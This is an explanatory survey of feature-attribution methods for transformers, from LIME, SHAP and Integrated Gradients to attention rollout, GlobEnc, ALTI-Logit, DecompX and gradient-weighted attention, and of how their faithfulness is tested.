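# Attribution methods built for transformers, and whether they are more faithful than older explainers

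## Attribution, the older explainers and the parts of a transformer

An attribution method, or explainer, scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. The parts are words or pieces of words in a text classifier, and pixels or small square patches in an image classifier. The scores usually appear as a heat map over the sentence or picture, and engineers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on something it should not.

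Several of the best-known attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, date from 2016 and 2017, when the transformer was new or did not yet exist. The transformer, a neural network built around an operation called attention, is now the standard architecture for language and for much of computer vision. Since 2020, researchers have built attribution methods specifically for transformers that use their attention weights. Measurements disagree on whether these methods describe the model more faithfully than the older explainers do.

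In symbols, take a model $f$ that maps an input $x$ with $d$ parts to one number. For a classifier that number is usually the logit of a chosen class, meaning the raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities, so the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". The method returns a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. A positive $\phi_i$ means that part $i$ raised the output and a negative one that it lowered it, though some methods discard the sign. Many of the older explainers, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out, aim at scores with a fixed sum:

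$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $x'$ is a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of content, such as a black image. The property is called completeness.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heat map can convince people even when it misrepresents how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction.

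In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. A map that highlights the snow is therefore faithful, even though it looks odd, while one that highlights the ears and muzzle would look much more sensible but would misrepresent what the classifier used. The faithful explanations also helped people judge the classifier. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it before seeing the explanations and 3 afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

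Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model. Faithfulness is still confused with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three explainers on a small language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It rated Integrated Gradients highly for faithfulness largely because the method highlighted words like "wonderful" and "engaging", and rated an attention-based method lower because it emphasized punctuation and other structural tokens. But if the model does use punctuation, the attention-based explanation is the more faithful one, so the ranking is evidence only about plausibility.

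The correct attribution scores for a large network are unknown, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg advised researchers to expect this variation and to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree for a given model and task.

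### Inside a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector of numbers. In the language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the tokens are word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, which applies nearly the same network to images by cutting each one into square patches and treating the patches as tokens. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. BERT and ViT both add a position embedding to each token's vector, because attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens.

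A transformer is a stack of identical blocks, and each block starts with attention. Three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Stack these as rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the attention map is

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The product $QK^T$ holds one number for every pair of tokens, which is large when the query of token $i$ matches the key of token $j$. The softmax makes each row positive with a sum of 1. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients nearly vanish. The output is $AV$, so the new vector for token $i$ is a weighted average of all the value vectors, with row $i$ of $A$ as the weights.

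*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes attention weights as governing how "important" every other token is to a token's next representation. That reading makes attention maps an obvious candidate for an explanation, but it ignores the size of the value vectors that the weights multiply. A large weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing to that representation.

Each block runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. It then joins their outputs and uses one more matrix to mix them. BERT-Base and ViT-Base both have 12 blocks of 12 heads, so one input produces 144 attention maps.

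The rest of the block is simpler. In the notation of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, with $z_{\ell-1}$ for the token vectors that enter block $\ell$, MSA for multi-head self-attention and LN for layer normalisation,

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The added terms on the right are residual connections, which carry each token's old vector past the operation unchanged. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. The original transformer normalised after the addition, while ViT normalises before each operation. The MLP, or feed-forward layer, applies two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them to each token separately, so attention is the only operation in the block that passes information between tokens.

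For classification, BERT and ViT add an extra token, [CLS], to the front of the sequence. The classifier reads only the final vector of this token, which corresponds to no word or patch, so whatever the model uses from the input must reach [CLS] through attention. In generative language models in the GPT line, a mask stops each token from attending to later tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the vector at the current position.

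### The older explainers

The simplest explainer is occlusion. Replace one part $p$ of the input with something neutral, such as a grey square, and record the change:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } p \text{ replaced})$$

Removing one word at a time can understate the importance of redundant words. If two words each suffice for the prediction, removing either one alone changes little, so both score near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed features one at a time from decision trees, where a single change often had no effect.

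Their own method, LIME, removes many parts at once. It draws random subsets of the words, or of the super-pixels (patches of similar pixels) in an image, and blanks out the rest. It runs the model on each altered input $z$ and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts survived and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to inputs close to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and a cap on how many may differ from zero keeps the explanation short. On classifiers simple enough that the right answer was known, sparse logistic regressions and decision trees using at most ten features per input, LIME recovered over 90% of the features that mattered. That is good evidence about small models. For a deep network Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful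 linear explanation, even close to the input.

SHAP comes from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of the input as players who share a payoff. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ parts and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The score of part $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

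The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the model's output from adding that part, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive explanations, only these values sum to the model's output, give absent parts a score of zero, and never lower a part's score when its contribution grows. Computing them exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ parts, which is infeasible for 196 patches. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression but replaces its heuristic weighting with a specific one. The scores still depend on how "absent" is defined.

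Other explainers use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. Gradient saliency reports the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ itself, often as an absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies it by the input:

$$\phi_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For text, $x_i$ is a word's embedding vector, and the score sums over its coordinates. Both methods need only a single backward pass, and both fail where the function has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034, so the feature responsible for the whole increase looks irrelevant.

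Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example the integral gives exactly 0.993, as completeness requires. By the chain rule, the terms inside the integral, summed over $i$, are the derivative of $f$ along the line, and integrating a derivative gives the difference between the endpoints. In practice, a sum over some 20 to 300 points replaces the integral. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived the method from axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Others later found counterexamples to their claim that only this method satisfies those axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms that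 do single it out within a class of methods.

The choice of baseline remains open. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while the baseline (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct relative to their baselines. With a black baseline for images, a black pixel scores zero however much the model relies on it, because it does not differ from the baseline.

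SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise $\epsilon$ added:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\epsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

A SmoothGrad map is less speckled than a plain saliency map. When the gradients are averaged with their signs, the result is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. Some versions average absolute values instead, which no longer gives that gradient and loses the direction of the effect, so "SmoothGrad" may refer to different methods in different papers.

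Grad-CAM was made for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and end in a stack of coarse feature maps $F^k$ that keep the picture's layout. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds them up, and keeps the positive part:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Bigr), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

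with $Z$ the number of positions in a map. Stretching $L$ to the size of the image gives the heat map.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it backward one layer at a time. In its basic rule, a unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

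Here $x_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the learned weight between units $i$ and $j$. The rule conserves relevance, meaning that each layer's relevances have the same sum as the output. In a network of ReLU units without bias terms, a common variant of the rule gives the same scores as gradient times input.

### Where transformers differ

LIME, SHAP, occlusion and the gradient methods run on a transformer without changes because they need only its outputs or gradients. For the same reason, they don't directly use the attention maps. Grad-CAM and classic LRP depend on the architecture, and several of their assumptions don't hold for a transformer.

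LRP's rule relies on the weight $w_{ij}$ being fixed after training, as it is in a convolutional network. In attention, both factors of the product $AV$ depend on the input, and the rule does not cover how to split relevance between them. Gradient times input also has trouble with products. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), it assigns 1 to each feature, so the attributions add up to 2 although the output is 1.

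Transformers also mix tokens, so after a few blocks the vector at a word's position contains information from many other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) traces this mixing for the [CLS] token in BERT on sentence pairs and finds that [CLS] gathers most of its context from around the token that separates the two sentences. An attention map in a late block therefore relates positions that no longer hold the original words. Explainers that score the input directly avoid this problem, but a method that uses attention has to undo the mixing.

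Softmax and layer normalisation cause different problems. Under softmax, raising one attention weight in a row must lower the others, so no weight can be judged alone. Layer normalisation removes scale, so doubling a token's vector leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. Gradient times input, summed over that vector, therefore comes to zero at each normalisation, and a backward pass that relies on it can lose the score it was meant to distribute. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five vision transformers with more elaborate designs, relevance vanished or grew several-fold as it passed through layers that had no LRP rule. The heat maps still highlighted the right object, so nobody looking at them would have noticed the error. Later versions of LRP add rules for attention and normalisation.

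Finally, a transformer has no last convolutional map for Grad-CAM to use. One can arrange ViT's patch tokens back into a grid, but the classifier uses only [CLS], so the gradient with respect to the last block's output patch tokens is exactly zero. One therefore has to pick an earlier layer. On EfficientViT, which uses a different form of attention, Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel hit the object less often than a random point would.

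They also argue that gradient and perturbation methods "conserve nothing", which leaves the meaning of their scores unspecified. This criticism is fair for saliency and occlusion but too strong for Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to a specific difference in the model's output, for transformers as for any other model.

### The deletion test

The most common check of faithfulness removes parts of the input in order of their heat map scores and records the model's output after each step. The output should fall quickly when the most relevant parts are removed first, and stay nearly unchanged for as long as possible when the least relevant are removed first. Papers on transformers often call these two tests positive and negative perturbation.

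Suppose a classifier is 95% sure that "a dull lifeless film" is a negative review, and a method ranks the words from most to least relevant as "dull", "lifeless", "film", "a". Removing them in that order might lower the probability to 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, an average of 0.55. Removing them in reverse might give 0.95, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50, an average of 0.775. Papers usually report this average as the area under the curve. A good ranking gives a low area when the most relevant parts are removed first and a high area when the least relevant are removed first, with a random order as the baseline.

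This test uses only the ranking of the scores, so a method can get their sizes badly wrong and still do well. The test also relies on the assumption that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption and decline to endorse. The result also depends on how "remove" is defined. With text, a common choice is to replace the word with BERT's mask token, but Devlin and colleagues note that this token never appears during fine-tuning. The output may therefore drop partly because the input is unlike anything the classifier was tuned on. Other metrics try to correct for this.

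Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have a built-in advantage on this test because they compute their scores by removing parts of the input, as the test does. The advantage is greatest when the explainer and the test replace the removed parts with the same thing.

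## Tracing attention forward through the layers

The simplest attention-based explanation averages the last block's attention map over the heads and takes the [CLS] row. It needs no gradients and no extra runs of the model, and its scores are positive and sum to 1. In 2019 researchers were already disputing whether such weights explain a prediction. Most of the models in that dispute had an attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word.

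### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 for a model that sorted newsgroup posts into hockey and baseball. Both figures rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, so much of the mismatch probably comes from the recurrent encoder mixing information between words before the attention layer.

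For the second test, they froze the trained model and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitutes on "was", and the model's score was 0.01 with either set. The substitutes they found were often nearly as different from the originals as possible.

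In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the more modest claim that attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They set the weights to zero from the highest down, rescaled the rest, and counted how many they had to remove before the classifier's decision changed. They then did the same with weights ranked by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 of their models with a context-reading encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Ranking by the product of each weight and its gradient often required the fewest removals, and Generic Attribution later used the same product inside transformers.

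Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the input, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights separately for each review, without showing that any model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They then trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions using different attention weights, and largely succeeded. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention differed substantially.

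But the new weights were less useful outside their own model. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context and combines the words using fixed weights. On IMDB, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with weights from the original model's attention, compared with 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. Trained attention therefore carries information about which words matter for the task. This is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a word can be informative in general without having driven a particular model's output.

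### What a one-layer model shows

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, approached the question mathematically. They took a classifier with a single attention layer, read through [CLS], and a linear output layer, with no residual connections or feed-forward layer. With one head, its output is

$$f(x) = \sum_t \alpha_t \, w \cdot v_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention [CLS] pays to token $t$, $v_t$ is the token's value vector and $w$ holds the weights of the output layer. Token $t$ thus adds exactly $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$ to the output, while an attention map reports only $\alpha_t$. If $w \cdot v_t$ is negative, the token counts against the class however brightly the map shows it. If it is zero, the token adds nothing.

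For long documents, they proved that LIME's score for a token that occurs once is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\, w \cdot \left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha^{h}_t v^{h}_t\right)$$

where $h$ marks the values that the placeholder for a removed word would have at the same position. LIME therefore recovers the token's contribution, up to a constant factor, minus that of the placeholder. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is

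$$\nabla_t f = \alpha_t W_V^{T} w + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_k}} \Bigl[w \cdot \Bigl(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Bigr)\Bigr] W_K^{T} q$$

with $W_V$ and $W_K$ the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ the query of [CLS]. The first term is the effect of changing the token's value vector while its attention weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing the weight itself.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that LIME and gradients are more informative than attention weights alone. This is hard to dispute in their model, because the formulas for both contain $w$ and the attention map does not. But the exact contribution $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$ also contains the attention weight, so the result is also a reason to combine attention with what it multiplies. They caution that the analysis may not apply directly to deeper networks.

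People still use raw attention. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites the dispute, agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter, and uses the attention on each sentence of a case to explain legal predictions. It also checks how the predictions change when the highest-scoring sentences are removed, which is better evidence than the weights themselves.

### Attention rollout

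In a deep transformer, an explanation based on attention must also undo the mixing of tokens in earlier blocks. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing attention back to the input tokens. Suppose a block did nothing except average the token vectors by attention and add the residual connection. With $\bar{A}$ for the attention map averaged over heads and $V$ for the token vectors stacked as rows, the block would compute

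$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + \bar{A}_\ell V_\ell = (\bar{A}_\ell + I)\,V_\ell$$

Halving the matrix makes each row sum to 1 again. Attention rollout then multiplies the matrices of all $L$ blocks:

$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

Entry $(i, j)$ of $R$ is the sum, over all paths through the blocks from input token $j$ to final position $i$, of the product of the weights along each path. The method uses the [CLS] row of $R$ as the explanation.

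Take a model with two blocks and the tokens [CLS], "dull" and "film", in that order. Let the first block's averaged attention map and the [CLS] row of the second be

$$\bar{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \bar{A}_2^{\text{[CLS]}} = (0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.6)$$

In the last block, [CLS] attends three times as much to "film" as to "dull". But in the first block "film" drew mostly on "dull". Adding the residual connections gives

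$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.4 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2^{\text{[CLS]}} = (0.6,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)$$

The score of "dull" is the sum of three paths, through [CLS], "dull" and "film" in the middle layer: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.27. The same calculation gives "film" 0.23 and [CLS] 0.50. Rollout therefore ranks "dull" above "film", the reverse of their order in the last block's attention.

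### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. An input token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the final [CLS] position without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the three paths to "dull" carry 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, for a score of 0.50, and the three to "film" carry 0.1, 0.05 and 0.3, for a score of 0.45. The scores do not have to sum to 1, because the method calculates each token's flow separately.

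Flow tends to spread importance more evenly than rollout, but it takes far more computation. Under Abnar and Zuidema's estimates, doubling the number of tokens makes rollout take 4 times as long and flow 16 times as long. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. Over 2,000 sentences, they compared the last layer's scores with those from occlusion, which replaced one token at a time with an "unknown" token. The mean rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. They also tested DistilBERT, a standard pretrained model compressed from BERT, after tuning it to classify the sentiment of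 film reviews. Its correlations with gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, so the large improvement on the small model barely carried over.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) is a more recent version of the flow idea. It replaces the attention weights with a more general "information tensor", which holds one matrix of capacities for each layer. It adds an artificial source and target to the network and solves for the maximum flow between them. The graph has $2 + t(l+1)$ nodes for $t$ tokens and $l$ layers, or 1,666 for a text of 128 tokens in BERT-Base. Each input token's score is the flow through it.

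### One map for every class

Rollout only multiplies attention maps. Its formula includes neither the chosen class nor the output layer that distinguishes between classes. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout therefore produces the same map whether it is used to explain the dog score or the cat score. Replacing the output layer's weights with random numbers would ruin the classifier but leave the map unchanged. Attention flow has the same limitation when it uses raw attention as its capacities.

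Rollout also cannot produce a negative score, since every number it multiplies is zero or more. Its scores therefore don't distinguish evidence against the prediction from evidence for it. The next section covers one remedy, which is to weight each attention map by its gradient for the chosen class. Several of the methods below instead trace more of the block's computation forward to the output.

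### Attention times the length of the vector

Rollout and flow also ignore the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. A head's output for token $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is token $j$'s value vector after the head's output matrix. If one token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.06. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, over three times as much, though its attention weight is six times smaller.

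Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using the length $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$ in place of $\alpha_{ij}$. They measured both quantities in BERT-Base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very high attention weights to [SEP], the token that separates two pieces of text, though changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between attention to [SEP] and the length of its vector, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. The same pattern was weaker for [CLS], commas and full stops. An attention map of BERT can therefore highlight tokens that contribute very little to the head's output.

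They also used the lengths to match German words with their English translations inside a translation model. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with lengths. The lengths did clearly better, but agreement with human alignments is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### GlobEnc: residual connections and layer normalisation

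Rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every block, but in BERT the residual connection usually contributes much more. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) measures the residual connection's actual share and also includes both of the block's layer normalisations. The standard deviation in each normalisation depends on all the tokens' contributions. Fixing it at its value for the given input makes the normalisation linear, so it can be applied to each token's contribution separately. GlobEnc fills each layer's matrix with the lengths of the resulting vectors and multiplies the matrices as in rollout. It leaves out the feed-forward layer, except for that layer's effect on the standard deviation.

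Modarressi and colleagues added the components one at a time and compared the final [CLS] scores with gradient-times-input scores on BERT-Base. The table gives the mean rank correlations for film review sentiment (SST-2), inference between sentences (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain).

| Contents of each layer's matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights with equal residual (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
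| Vector lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same plus first layer normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Most of the gain comes from using the vector lengths and the actual residual. Adding only the first normalisation eliminates that gain. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few unusually large learned weights in the first normalisation tend to have opposing counterparts in the second, so they suspect that the two normalisations partly cancel. Including more of a block can evidently worsen the scores if the second normalisation is still left out.

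GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 with gradient times input shows that the two methods largely agree. It cannot show that GlobEnc is more faithful, because gradient times input is itself one of the older explainers and has known failures.

### ALTI-Logit: contributions to a particular word

Measuring contributions by vector length has another weakness, since a long vector may point away from the sum it belongs to. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 0), which add up to (2, 0). If credit is assigned by length, the second token receives a quarter of it, although its vector points in the opposite direction to the sum.

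*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, which scores each contribution by how close it lies to the output vector. With $T_i(x_j)$ for token $j$'s contribution to output $y_i$ of the attention part of a block, including the residual connection and normalisation, the score is

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\bigr)$$

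where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. In the example, the first token gets all the credit and the second gets none. ALTI then rescales each row to sum to 1 and multiplies the layers as rollout does. It beat gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, in deletion tests on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, another BERT-like model. The differences were small on short sentences and larger on long reviews. But ALTI still gives one map for every class, and sets opposing evidence to zero.

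ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023), adds the link to the output for generative language models. In such a model, each block adds a vector to the running total carried by the residual connections, and the logit of a candidate next word $w$ is the product of the final total with a vector $U_w$ for that word. The attention part of block $\ell$ therefore changes the logit by a definite amount, which splits into one number $T^\ell(x_j)\cdot U_w$ for each position $j$ it draws on. These numbers can be negative. Since position $j$ already holds a mixture of words, ALTI-Logit divides its number among the input tokens $s$ by their shares $M^{\ell-1}_{js}$ from ALTI:

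$$\phi_s = \sum_\ell \sum_j \bigl(T^\ell(x_j)\cdot U_w\bigr)\, M^{\ell-1}_{js}$$

In a worked example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The token scores omit what the feed-forward layers add directly to the logit.

They tested ALTI-Logit by asking why a model preferred one word to another, such as "has" to "have", in sentences where grammar identifies the earlier word that should determine the choice. They ranked the earlier words by score and took the reciprocal of that word's rank, so first place counts 1 and second place ½. On six models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families, ALTI-Logit aligned with the grammatical evidence better than gradients, gradient times input and erasing words. Its advantage over a version without the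 mixing shares was clearest when the word that should determine the choice was far from the verb. The test assumes that a model that gets the grammar right does so by using the word a linguist would point to. Later work compared ALTI-Logit with layer-wise relevance propagation.

### DecompX: keeping the vectors

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer. Suppose the vector at one position contains a part from "not" and a part from "good", and the next layer's matrix removes the first part and keeps the second. A method that stores only each part's share scales both parts equally, so it cannot reflect this difference.

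*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps a separate vector for every input token at every position:

$$x_i^{\ell} = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Here $x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$ is the part of position $i$'s vector that came from input token $k$. Attention is a weighted sum, so it can act on each part separately. Normalisation can too, if the standard deviation is held fixed.

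The main addition is the feed-forward layer. Its nonlinear function $a$ can't simply be applied to each token's part of the input, because the results generally wouldn't add up to the output. DecompX replaces $a$ with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct output for the actual input $u$, and multiplies every part by the line's slope, $a(u)/u$. For example, if a unit uses ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero, and receives 3 from one token and −1 from another, its input and output are both 2. The slope is therefore 1, and the parts stay 3 and −1. If the unit instead receives 2 and −3, the output and slope are both 0, so both tokens are assigned zero. Yet the second token mattered, because without it the output would have been 2. The parts add up to the exact output under this rule, but other ways of dividing it are possible.

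DecompX also divides the constant bias terms among the tokens, then passes the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classifier. Each token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores add up to the class's logit. Modarressi and colleagues report that DecompX beat gradient-based methods and earlier vector-based ones by a significant margin in standard faithfulness tests across several text datasets. They did not compare it with LIME or SHAP, citing earlier findings that these were inefficient and less reliable.

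GlobEnc, ALTI-Logit and DecompX all treat the attention weights as fixed. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes how ALTI-Logit treats both the attention matrix and the standard deviation in the normalisation as constants. These methods therefore omit the second term of the one-layer gradient, which is the effect of a token on its own attention weight. If a word matters mainly because it redirects attention towards other words, they will attribute its effect to those words.

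### TokenTM: the same repair for images

*Token Transformation Matters* (2024) applies the argument about value vectors to vision transformers. It describes each layer's output as a weighted combination of the original tokens, which the residual connection carries forward, and transformed tokens. It argues that earlier explanations for these models relied on the attention weights and ignored the transformation. Its method, TokenTM, measures how much each layer transforms each token and combines this with the attention weights across the whole network. The paper reports that the resulting heat maps are more faithful than those from earlier methods.

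## Generic Attribution: weighting attention by its gradient

Rollout gives the same map for every class, but multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of a class's logit with respect to that weight makes the map specific to that class. Serrano and Smith had ranked weights by this product in models with a single attention layer. Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf then used gradients in a similar way throughout a transformer in Transformer Attribution and its simpler successor, Generic Attribution (GA).

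### Transformer Attribution

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* introduced Transformer Attribution. The method first runs a form of LRP from the class's output back through the network, which gives every entry of every attention map a relevance score. With $R^{(b)}$ for these scores in block $b$, and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ for the gradients of the class's output with respect to the attention map, it computes

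$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\bigl[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\bigr]$$

$\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, the superscript $+$ sets negative numbers to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The method multiplies the resulting matrices across the blocks, as rollout does, and uses the [CLS] row of the product as the explanation.

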